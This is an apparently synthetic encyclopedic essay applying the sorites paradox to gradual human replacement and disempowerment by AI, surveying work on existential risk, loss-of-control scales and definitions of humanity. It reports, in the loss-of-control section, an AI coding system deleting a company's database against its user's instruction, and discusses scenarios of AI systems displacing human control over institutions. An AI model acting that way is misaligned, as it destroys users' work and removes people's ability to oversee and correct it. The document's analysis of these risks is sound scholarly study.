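# Gradual replacement of humans and the vague threshold of catastrophe

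## The sorites argument applied to human replacement

Gradual human replacement is a hypothetical process in which beings of another kind take humanity's place, by descent, modification or substitution, through changes so small that none looks like a disaster. In a related process, disorganisation, humans survive but lose the ability to act together and steer their institutions. Unlike sudden catastrophes such as an asteroid strike, these processes have no obvious date. Writers on existential risk have described several of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) mentions Nick Bostrom's slow "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes human potential, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" scenario, in which harms from artificial intelligence accumulate until society collapses.

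If such a process ends somewhere terrible, it seems we should be able to say when it became terrible. Yet any date looks arbitrary, because the day before was almost the same. This difficulty has the structure of the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, in which many small, seemingly harmless steps lead from a true claim to a false one.

### The hundred-step series

The argument uses a series of possible steps in human history, numbered from 0 to 100. Step 0 is humanity as it is, and step 100 is a future that the person judging the series considers catastrophic. One judge might have in mind a planet with no humans left, and another a planet where humans live comfortably but decide nothing. Each step differs very little from the one before it. There are slightly more successors (beings that take humanity's place, whether or not they descend from humans), or slightly fewer decisions that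 require a human's consent. A judge who compares steps 41 and 42 finds no difference that would make only one of them a disaster.

The number 100 is used only for convenience. If a hundredth of the way still seems like a large change, each step can be divided into a thousand smaller ones without changing the argument. The smoothness is also an idealisation, since real trajectories may branch, reverse or jump. Jedlička (2026) makes this point against gradual scenarios of AI risk in *Why do we need social singularity?*

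"Step 42 is no catastrophe" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the change from step 41 to step 42 is no catastrophe. That may well be true of all hundred changes without paradox, because a hundred small losses can add up to a great one. It could also mean that humanity at step 42 has not suffered a catastrophe compared with humanity at step 0. The puzzle arises only on this second reading, which is about stages rather than changes.

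### The argument forwards and backwards

The argument has two premises:

- Step 0 is not a catastrophe.
- For every step *n* from 0 to 99, if step *n* is not a catastrophe, then step *n* + 1 is not a catastrophe.
- Therefore step 100 is not a catastrophe.

The second premise, called the tolerance premise, is that one small step never changes the verdict. Since step 0 is harmless, step 1 must be harmless too, and by the same reasoning so must step 2. A hundred such inferences lead to the conclusion that step 100 is harmless, so the judge must withdraw the initial verdict on it. Each inference uses only modus ponens, the rule that "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A".

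Historians usually credit the original sorites argument to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more will not make one. So a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Ancient writers recognised that such arguments come in pairs, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*.

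The backward argument for the hundred-step series starts from the judge's verdict that step 100 is a catastrophe. If step *n* + 1 is a catastrophe, then so is step *n*, since the two hardly differ. So step 99 is a catastrophe, and so is step 98, and so on down to step 0, which is the present. By this argument, humanity has already suffered the catastrophe that the judge feared.

It would be a mistake to think that the backward argument needs a new assumption. "If step *n* is not a catastrophe, then step *n* + 1 is not" and "if step *n* + 1 is a catastrophe, then step *n* is" are contrapositives, and in standard logic they are equivalent. Writing *C*(*n*) for "step *n* is a catastrophe", the judge holds three claims that cannot all be true:

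- not-*C*(0)
- *C*(100)
- for every *n* from 0 to 99, if not-*C*(*n*) then not-*C*(*n* + 1)

The tolerance premise therefore does not favor complacency over alarm. It implies that every stage of replacement deserves the same verdict, but it does not determine which one. Someone who uses it to argue that slow replacement is harmless has to explain why an opponent cannot use it to argue that the present is a calamity.

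An obvious response is to reject the tolerance premise, and there is a good case for doing so. The logician George Boolos, whose point appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, observed that such a premise implies absurdities as well as plausible conditionals. Here it implies that if step 0 is not a catastrophe, then neither is step 100, which the judge denies. But if step 0 is not a catastrophe and step 100 is, there must be a first catastrophic step, *k*. Rejecting the premise therefore leaves a sharp boundary between steps *k* – 1 and *k*, which the judge could not tell apart in any way that matters. Theories of vagueness differ mainly over how to avoid this boundary or accept it.

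### Why the tolerance premise is hard to give up

The word "tolerance" comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. His *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* (1976) considers words whose application depends on how much there is of some underlying quality, as "heap" depends on size. Such a word is tolerant if some positive amount of change in the quality is always "too small to make any difference" to whether the word rightly applies. One of his examples, taken from the mathematician Alexander Esenin-Volpin, is childhood. Nobody stops being a child between one heartbeat and the next, yet after enough heartbeats the child is an adult.

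Wright gives different reasons for different words. "Heap" is a word for rough use, and it would be silly to count grains to check whether somebody had poured out a heap of sand as instructed. "Child" has a social role, because people expect things of adults that they do not expect of children. It seems irrational and unfair to base large differences in rights and duties on a tiny difference in maturity. Wright thinks that when a law has to do this, as with the voting age, we accept it with a sense of injustice.

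"Catastrophe" seems closer to "child" than to "heap". Calling a stage catastrophic implies that people had strong reason to prevent it, perhaps at great sacrifice, and that those who brought it about deserve serious blame. If all of this applied to step 58 and none of it to step 57, a large moral difference would depend on a change that seems too small to justify it. This is probably the best reason to accept the tolerance premise here, and it comes from the moral use of the word rather than from careless speech.

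Wright argues that tolerance follows from a popular picture of language, in which speakers follow rules they can discover by reflecting on how they use, teach and explain their words. Rules that include tolerance give contradictory instructions, yet people use these words informatively, so he rejects the picture rather than accepting tolerance. He also discusses a way of resisting tolerance from the start. Two neighbouring states may agree that there should be a border without agreeing where. It does not follow that one step towards the other country always leaves a traveller in the first.

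The analogy is imperfect, since the two states have at least agreed that there will be a frontier, and nobody has made such an agreement about "catastrophe". (Wright thinks that defenders of the popular picture must reject it.) Still, it shows how easily we can slide from one claim to a much stronger one. It may be true of every step in the series that nobody can show it to be the decisive one, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that each step leaves the verdict unchanged.

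Sorites arguments also arise for other moral judgments. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes a zygote growing in an artificial incubator. Suppose it is permissible to end the zygote's life rather than a cat's, and that one more millisecond of development never changes this. Then it is permissible to end a three-year-old child's life rather than a cat's. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, although hardly anyone can identify the millisecond that makes the difference.

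Some people respond to such arguments by rejecting the first step. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson discusses a slippery-slope argument against abortion: if abortion is permissible at one moment, it is permissible at the next, and so on until just before birth, which is absurd, so it was never permissible. The equivalent for the hundred-step series would be to condemn step 1 because step 100 is terrible. Asgeirsson objects that, given tolerance, the same reasoning would leave nothing permissible at all. In the series, it would condemn step 0 as well as step 1.

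He accepts that some slippery-slope arguments are respectable, but these depend on empirical claims about consequences. Someone might argue that a society at step 10 is likely to reach step 20, because those who gained from the early steps will have the power to push for more. That could be a serious reason to stop at step 9. But it rests on a prediction that evidence could support or undermine, and the reason would be just as serious if everyone knew exactly where catastrophe began.

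### Borderline cases and the forced march

In the borderline cases between the clear stages at either end, "catastrophe" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the everyday example of whether an elevator is a vehicle. A car clearly is one, but people disagree about elevators, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions. We should likewise expect people judging the hundred-step series to be consistent near the ends and to waver in the middle.

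Dougherty points out that a word can also be vague because it depends on several features rather than a single scale. "Morally responsible", for example, depends on rationality, self-governance and a capacity to act on ethical reasons, so a person with some of these but not others is a borderline case. "Catastrophe" is plausibly vague in this way. One stage of replacement might have billions of humans with no say in anything, and another a few thousand humans who govern themselves. A sorites series can still be built by changing one feature a little at a time, but there will be many routes between the same two endpoints, and the borderline cases on one route may not resemble those on another.

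The forced march, a name Åkerman credits to a 1994 work by Horgan, presents the argument as a series of questions. An examiner takes the judge through the steps in order and asks at each one whether it is a catastrophe. The judge says no at step 0 and again at step 1. If she keeps saying no through step 100, she contradicts a verdict she was certain of. If she switches to yes somewhere, say at step 63, the examiner will ask what happened between steps 62 and 63, and any answer she gives would have served equally well one step earlier.

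She could respond honestly to a borderline case by saying "it is unclear" or refusing to answer, but there will still be a first stage at which she stops saying "no", perhaps step 45. The examiner can then ask why step 44 was clear when step 45 is not. The range of borderline cases seems to have no clear boundary either.

How much the exercise proves is uncertain. If the judge switches at step 63, that is a fact about her on that day, and she might switch at step 55 if the examiner started from the other end. Åkerman argues that such results cannot support a theory of what vague words apply to unless independent principles connect what speakers do with what their words are true of. The forced march does show that anyone who has to give verdicts along the series, and wants to get both ends right, must at some point treat two nearly identical situations differently.

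### Vagueness, ignorance, ambiguity and disagreement

Several other things could make a judge hesitate over a stage in the series, and they call for different remedies.

One is plain ignorance. Suppose that at step 40 successors run the power grid, and nobody knows whether humans could take it back. The judge might withhold a verdict until engineers have tried. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case like this a relative borderline case, because the uncertainty is relative to a particular means of settling it and a better means might remove it. An absolute borderline case resists every method of inquiry. If the judge learns everything about step 40, down to the last switch, and still cannot say whether humanity has suffered a catastrophe, then more facts are not what she lacks. (One family of theories holds that even this is ignorance of a special and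 incurable kind, about where the word's hidden boundary lies.)

Ambiguity is easier to resolve than vagueness. Suppose that at step 80 no member of the species *Homo sapiens* is alive, but the successors descend from humans and keep up human languages and customs. One judge reports that humanity has died out and another that it is flourishing. They may mean different things by "humanity", the biological species or a continuing civilisation, and each can say which she meant, since both are ordinary uses of the word. A speaker cannot settle the threshold of "catastrophe" in this way. Nobody who used the word yesterday meant "step 63 or later" by it, so announcing today that this is what it means would be a new stipulation. The distinction is open to dispute, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression is related to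 many meanings. Even on that view, asking the speaker what she meant will not pick out one step.

People can disagree about a moral question even when the facts are known and the words are clear. Two judges look at step 90, where the successors are happy and the few remaining humans have no influence over anything. One thinks the happiness makes up for the lost self-government, the other thinks nothing could, and each would call the case clear. Dougherty reports that defenders of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for our judgements to get right or wrong, distinguish disagreeing from failing to agree. People who both regard a case as borderline fail to agree on a verdict, but they are not disagreeing, because neither asserts what the other denies. The two judges at step 90 are disagreeing, and making the word "catastrophe" more precise would not reconcile them.

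### The ends have to differ

None of this is paradoxical unless the two ends of the series deserve different verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a word that is true of the first member of a series and false of the last, an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, and neighbours that differ only incrementally. The hundred-step series meets the first of these conditions by stipulation, because it ends at a future that the judge regards as catastrophic. For someone who thinks that the successors' world is as good as ours, both ends are acceptable, and the forward argument reaches a conclusion that she already believed.

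Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, compare two imaginary procedures for mind uploading. In one, microscopic devices gradually take over from the neurons of a living brain. In the other, technicians preserve and scan the brain, destroying it, and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people believe that the patient survives the gradual procedure but dies in the scan. Wiley and Koene connect the two procedures through a series of intermediate cases, varying first the distance between the old brain and the new one, from tens of microns to metres or more, and then the speed of replacement. They find no point in the series where survival could reasonably turn into death, and conclude that both procedures deserve the same verdict, whether that is survival or death.

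A critic might dismiss this as a sorites argument. Its proponents reply that in a real sorites nobody disputes that the endpoints differ. That difference is "a *premise* of the paradox", whereas in their case it is the point under discussion. This seems right about the structure, but it doesn't follow that a chain of small steps can show the ends to be alike, since a similar chain would show that a grain is a heap. Their case depends on a separate stipulation that every procedure in the chain yields the same artificial brain, identical to the last atom.

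The two ends of the hundred-step series differ enormously in their physical and social facts, but whether they differ in value is an open question. The small size of the steps cannot settle that either way. Anyone who judges step 100 to be worse than step 0 has to compare the two directly and give reasons, which is a substantial dispute of its own. But if those reasons are good, the lack of a visible boundary does not weaken them. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke made this point about right and wrong at the start of the eighteenth century. In a passage that Dougherty quotes, he says that a painter can shade one colour into another so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find where they meet, although white and black still differ entirely.

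If the ends do differ, the judge may want to know where the line between them falls, or whether there is one. Derek Parfit asked this about series in which one person gradually turns into another. Wiley and Koene set out the answers he considered: identity might change sharply at some point, it might fade smoothly, or questions about the middle cases might be what he called empty, with no answer that we should expect to find.

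Whether a sharp threshold exists is a separate question from whether it matters. Wiley and Koene note that a man of thirty may share only part of his identity with the boy he was at ten, although everyone says without qualification that the boy survived. "Catastrophe" is likewise an all-or-nothing label for losses that may grow by degrees. If a judge learned that the word begins to apply at step 63, she could still wonder why the change from step 62 to 63 deserves more concern than the equally small change from 61 to 62. A judge convinced that no such step exists might still have to pick one if she wanted to decide in advance when to try to stop the process.

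## What changes when humans are replaced or disorganised

To score the stages of the hundred-step series, a judge needs to know which features of humanity to look at. The phrase "a human future" covers at least six features. The inhabitants of such a future belong to the species *Homo sapiens*, descend from people alive today, and exist in large numbers. They have mental capacities like ours, care about roughly the things we care about, and control the institutions that govern their lives. All six features are present at step 0, so we rarely need to separate them.

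Humanity's species, descent, population, mental capacities, values and control could later change separately, because they depend on different causes and change at different speeds. Low birth rates could shrink the population to a tenth of its size within a few centuries without altering anyone's mental capacities. Values can shift within a lifetime, while natural selection usually takes many thousands of years to produce a new species. A government can hand a decision to a machine in an afternoon. Replacement mostly affects species, descent and population, and disorganisation mostly affects control, but either process could also change how people think and what they value.

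### Extinction without the death of a line

Palaeontologists often divide one continuous line of descent into several species, called chronospecies. If the fossils at one end differ enough from those at the other, researchers give them different names, even when the population never split or died out. The earlier species disappears when the later name takes over, but this is only a pseudoextinction, because the animals left descendants. For example, many researchers regard the living American bison as a descendant of the larger *Bison antiquus* of the last Ice Age. On this view, the older species is gone but its line survives, unlike that of the dodo, which left no descendants.

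There is no sharp boundary between two chronospecies. Every bison belonged to the same species as its mother, by any test a biologist could apply to the pair. In practice, researchers often place the boundary at a gap in the fossil record. If they had a complete series of skeletons, they would have to choose where to draw it.

Testing who can breed with whom does not settle the matter either. According to Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, sexually reproducing populations are separate species if they are reproductively isolated. Even if people at each step of the series could have children with people at the next, people at step 0 might not be able to have children with people at step 100, since small incompatibilities can add up. This is not paradoxical, because "can interbreed with" is a relation between two groups, and it can hold between all the neighbours but fail between the ends.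 The paradox returns when we ask at which step people stopped being *Homo sapiens*.

*Homo sapiens* could end this way. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, considers the possibility that we evolve into another species of *Homo*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not count this as the extinction of humanity, or see anything particularly bad about it. Nick Bostrom, whom she quotes, wrote that a change large enough to prevent interbreeding with present-day humans "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

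### What "humanity" refers to

The dictionary definition of humanity is all living human beings taken together. On this definition, humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Finneron-Burns tests it against three imagined cases in which the species survives:

- In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their own needs but cannot rebuild the population.
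- In "The Stupid Virus", an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, so that complex language, art and science come to an end.
- In "Hell on Earth", every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

She suspects most people would say humanity was over in all three cases. If so, "humanity" must refer to more than a collection of living bodies.

One alternative is that humanity is something that continues through time while its members come and go, as a forest outlives its trees. Finneron-Burns discusses a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the one before. Frick thinks the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. On another view, humanity consists of abilities and achievements, which need not belong to humans. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating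 intelligent life", and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. On this view, humanity could exist in a world with no humans, only uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers.

Finneron-Burns's own definition of humanity requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Under it, humanity ends in each of her three cases, and also if uploads or artificial intelligence replace us, however capable they are.

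She notes that the dictionary definition is vague: if one survivor is not humanity, it is unclear how many would be. She compares this to asking how many grains make a heap, and takes the lack of an answer as further evidence that the definition is not very useful. But her own definition has the same problem, since there is no clear minimum of reason, culture or flourishing either. If vagueness is a reason to reject a definition of humanity, it is probably a reason to reject every interesting one.

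The number of requirements in a definition also affects when humanity counts as having ended. A definition with four requirements is no longer met once any one of them fails, so it will tend to put the end early. Bostrom's definition requires only intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it will put the end late or never. Two judges using these two definitions could therefore disagree by fifty steps about when humanity ended, even if neither is unsure about a borderline case.

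### Terminal, final and normative extinction

"Extinction" has several senses too. In an article for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres mentions at least six types of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out forever. Final extinction happens if our species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have.

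These types can occur in different combinations. If *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another intelligent species, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If machines without conscious experience took over the planet, and we thought that successors ought to be conscious, the extinction would be both terminal and normative, but it would not be final if such machines count as successors.

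Each type has its own borderline cases. Terminal extinction is fairly sharp if the last humans die, but in a gradually changing lineage it is as vague as the boundary of the species. Final extinction depends on what counts as taking our place. Presumably uploads that continue our cities and languages would count and bacteria would not. Automated factories that go on making goods for nobody are a less clear case, as is a clever species that evolves from rats twenty million years later. How vague normative extinction is depends on which attribute is missing. Some people think consciousness is all or nothing, whereas wisdom, kindness and self-government plainly come in degrees.

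Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which futures are best. Torres also distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. This distinction matters for slow replacement because going extinct could be painless. If every human dies of old age and each generation is slightly smaller or slightly less human than the last, the process causes no additional deaths. Anyone who objects to such a future must object mainly to the state it leads to, or to the loss of something other than lives.

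### Disconnection without an essence

The definitions so far mostly concern what our successors would be like. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) asks whether they would still belong to the same system as us.

He distinguishes narrow humanity, the biological species, from the Wide Human, which is the worldwide network of people and their languages, legal codes, cities and machines. Something is a wide human as long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it to some degree, so farm animals, mobile phones and even toothbrushes qualify.

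On Roden's account, a posthuman originates in the network but no longer belongs to it, because technical changes let it function and replicate on its own. Its descendants are posthumans too, in a "wide" sense of descent that includes manufacture as well as birth. A genetically altered colony could become posthuman, and so could a population of machines that mines its own materials and builds its own replacements. Present-day AI systems are not posthuman, since people have to build, power and maintain them.

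Roden prefers this account to one based on a human essence, a set of properties that nothing human can lack. He argues that essences play no role in our best scientific explanations of how living things and technologies arise, which refer to particular populations and the causal processes that affect them. He therefore treats both *Homo sapiens* and the Wide Human as complex historical individuals, which have parts instead of instances. An essence would make the change easier to judge. If rationality were essential to humans, for example, our descendants would stop being human when they stopped being rational, and we could ask how bad it is to lose rationality.

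Nicholas Agar proposed a simpler view of this kind, on which radically enhanced people become posthuman when a reproductive barrier separates them from the rest of humanity. Roden thinks this relies too heavily on the biology of the past. Reproductive barriers would matter less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, and the test is no use for beings that do not reproduce sexually.

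One of his examples is a group of people who share thoughts directly, in a rich, non-linguistic format. They might eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express, such as that snow is white. This would be hard to call an enhancement or a decline, since they would have lost one central capacity and gained another. But they might no longer be able to take part in our society, or we in theirs.

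Roden replaces a question about inner nature with one about dependence, which also comes in degrees. He accepts that a disconnection could happen slowly compared with individual lifetimes and could remain partial. Some of the non-linguistic thinkers might keep a vestigial ability to talk to us. A machine colony might manage alone except for one component it buys from human factories every ten years. If it bought the component every thousand years, we would probably call it independent, but no particular interval marks the change.

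Under Roden's definition, wide humans must contribute to the network as well as depend on it. People whom machines fed and housed, but who contributed nothing to the network, would not strictly qualify, although they would still be *Homo sapiens*. Roden describes biological humans as "obligatory" components at present, because cities and financial markets depend on them much as an animal depends on its organs. The theory of gradual disempowerment is about what could happen if that dependence ended.

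### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without them. The paper argues that the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

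In the economy, the two kinds of influence support each other. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of the United States' gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. Cultures need people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it would tend to disappear with them.

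The next step is the arrival of machines that can do these jobs better or more cheaply. Past inventions took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated work. The argument assumes that artificial intelligence could eventually compete with people at almost all cognitive work. Even if no machine sought power or disobeyed anyone, a firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and a state that relied on human officers would fear falling behind its rivals. People would also stop training for jobs that they expected machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

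As people become less needed, they lose influence. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of automated firms, a government has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Machines could draft laws too complicated for anyone to understand unaided. Machines could also write and circulate cultural material that other machines select, so a destructive ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

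The paper argues that losses of human influence in one area can spread to the rest, because the channels through which institutions influence each other work equally well for good and bad purposes. One institution may therefore fail to correct another. Suppose that automation destroys wages and the government responds by taxing automated firms and paying everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, the firms can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If the state regulates culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe.

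The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are in certain ways more vibrant than ever, with better tools and wider audiences, yet have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

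The early stages could look like progress. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages would therefore be a misleading measure of whether people were losing their place in the economy, because they would rise during part of the decline.

The argument that institutions respond to those they depend on is plausible, and the history of taxation and representation gives it some support. But the effect need not be decisive. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, although it also continued to tax its citizens. The argument also depends on machines becoming competitive in nearly every role, including those where people might pay more for a human.

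The paper describes disempowered humans as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", but the word "meaningfully" leaves the threshold for disempowerment open.

### Accumulating harms and the role of resistance

The "boiling frog" scenario comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025). In Jedlička's summary, Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event is enough, with "accumulative" risks, in which many less severe harms gradually erode a society's resilience. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. These harms eventually converge and trigger an irreversible collapse.

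The two theories place the vague boundary in different parts of the process. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, which historians could date at least roughly. They would find it harder to date the stage at which society became so fragile that a shock it would once have survived could destroy it. In gradual disempowerment there may be no collapse at all. Shops stay open and elections take place on schedule, so even the final stage is hard to recognise.

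Jedlička objects that both theories leave out most of what people would do in response. They include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows the process. He thinks that people who lose jobs or freedoms will organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Psychological research on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, suggests that some people will resist machines that manage their lives. Others will defend the machines because they have become attached to them or earn their living from them. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ.

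Jedlička also suggests that a society might react to a threshold before reaching it. People who expected machines to surpass them could redirect research through regulation or revolt, and might prevent the event they feared. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth and uniform decline, but weaker reasons to expect that people would keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates the objection by arguing that those who resist automation will lose out to those who do not, and that automated security forces could suppress protest. Which view is right probably depends on whether resistance comes early, while strikes can still hurt employers. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

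Even if resistance made human influence fall, recover and then fall again, a judge would still have to decide what level of influence was too low, and might have to do so more than once.

### Measuring lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines three degrees of losing control over AI systems instead of setting a single threshold. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when an AI coding system deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it with considerable effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

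The degrees depend on two quantities. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. To put numbers on them, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then converted cost in dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

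An event that costs one dollar scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, and comes from a US government threshold for disasters of national importance. Eight of the scenarios were Bounded, and four, all extinctions, were Strict.

Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying the cost by ten always adds about 6.8 points. A $1.3 billion event and a $1.5 billion event differ by less than half a point, although they fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries should be taken as exact. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two quantities are effectively one number for these 12 scenarios.

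A more serious limitation for this report is that they exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Economic cost would also be a poor measure of it. In a world of relative disempowerment, output could grow every year while people lost the ability to direct it. They do recognise that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to identify when control was lost.

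*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes disempowerment directly by describing the state of humanity with three quantities: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Agency runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence over civilisation, to 1, where their influence is strong and effective. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this is "not a calibrated scale or a universal threshold". The number also does not show how influence is distributed, so a dictator with complete control and a democracy with the same total control could receive the same score.

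Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so a low score alone would not establish it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate the level of agency from the probability of avoiding its permanent loss under a given hazardous process. A country under temporary emergency rule might have little agency but an excellent chance of recovering it. A prosperous society that had forgotten how to run its own power stations might have more agency today but a much higher risk of losing it permanently.

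They define similar probabilities for avoiding extinction and for avoiding irreversible collapse, and warn against multiplying the three together. If each probability is 0.9, multiplying them gives about 0.73 as the chance of avoiding all three disasters, but this assumes that the disasters are independent. The chance is 0.9 if all three would happen in exactly the same circumstances, and 0.7 if no two could happen together. Independence is especially doubtful when one process weakens the economy, culture and state at once.

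### Three futures on six scales

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Consider three versions of the hundred-step series.

In the first case, parents edit their children's genes over many generations. Their descendants are numerous and govern themselves, but they gradually become a different species with different minds and, later, different values.

In the second case, people remain *Homo sapiens* and live as comfortable dependants of unconscious machines that run everything. Over time their values change to suit this life, and eventually their mental capacities decline through lack of use.

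In the third scenario, people have few children and create uploads as their heirs. The uploads think as we do and keep our values. They come to outnumber the remaining humans, who hold on to most public offices for a while. The last human dies at step 100.

Each of the six features starts with a score of 100 at step 0. Species membership is the share of society's members, including uploads, who are *Homo sapiens*, and descent is the share who have human forebears by birth. Population is the number of people with such forebears, compared with today. Control is the share of important decisions that those people can reverse. Mental capacities and values are each scored by how closely the typical member resembles us. The table gives the step at which each score first falls to 50. The numbers are stipulated to fit the stories.

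| Feature | Edited descendants | Comfortable dependants | Upload heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | 30 | never | 40 |
| Descent | never | never | 40 |
| Population | never | never | 20 |
| Mental capacities | 55 | 85 | never |
| Values | 80 | 60 | never |
| Control over institutions | never | 25 | 70 |

Suppose a future counts as "no longer human" once the relevant score falls to 50. For a judge who cares only about species, the edited descendants reach this threshold at step 30 and the upload heirs at step 40, but the comfortable dependants never do. For a judge who cares only about control, the dependants reach it first, at step 25, and the edited descendants never do. For a judge who cares only about values, the dependants reach it at step 60 and the edited descendants at step 80, but the upload heirs never do.

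Combining the features does not produce agreement, because there are several ways to combine them. If losing any one feature is enough, the upload heirs stop being human at step 20, the dependants at step 25 and the edited descendants at step 30. If it takes three, the steps are 40 for the upload heirs, 80 for the edited descendants and 85 for the dependants, so the last two have changed places. If it takes all six, every one of these futures remains human to the end. Bostrom's definition would give the same result, since all three contain intelligent life that originated on Earth. (Derek Parfit's Combined Spectrum, which varies a person's body and mind together, raises a similar problem for personal identity.)

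The cutoff of 50 is arbitrary too. The same might seem true of any value of α, the fraction of expected value whose loss makes an event an existential catastrophe. Suppose we lower the cutoff to 20 and still count the loss of any one feature as enough. The dependants' control falls steadily from step 0 and is gone by step 50, so it reaches 20 at step 40. The share of *Homo sapiens* among the edited descendants starts to fall at step 10, reaches 20 at step 42 and is zero by step 50. In the third future, that of the upload heirs, the population halves by step 20, then dwindles slowly until step 100, and reaches 20 only at step 68. If no other feature reaches 20 sooner, the upload heirs are now the last to stop being human, though they were the first when the cutoff was 50.

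## Whether the end of the series is a loss, and by whose standards

The six scores for the three invented futures measure how much people have changed, but a large change need not be bad. If the end of a series is not a loss, the series has no threshold of catastrophe.

### Successors who share what made humans matter

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that an impartial judge, who gives no extra weight to beings because they belong to her own group, should not focus on the human species. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists would classify them as another species, that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves thinks the same of replacement by genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence, or a rival animal species that displaced us after a chance mutation, provided that the newcomers had the two properties she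 thinks make humans special among the species now on Earth. One is an unusually high capacity for well-being, which she treats as a high degree of sentience. The other is the intelligence to raise living standards, support large populations and perhaps settle other planets.

It is hard to explain why species should matter apart from such properties. If a test showed that a rare mutation made a hospital patient a different species from her doctors, her pain would be as bad as before, and they would have the same reason to treat it. But this example concerns how to treat someone who already exists. We would need a further argument to show that we should be indifferent between a future with our descendants and one with equally happy strangers.

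In a footnote, Greaves goes further and suggests that it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. Intelligent and sentient successors could bring this about, but so could an AI with no feelings that replaces humanity and then creates many flourishing beings of some other kind. She thinks the second outcome need not be an existential catastrophe, which is roughly the loss of a large fraction of the value expected of humanity's future.

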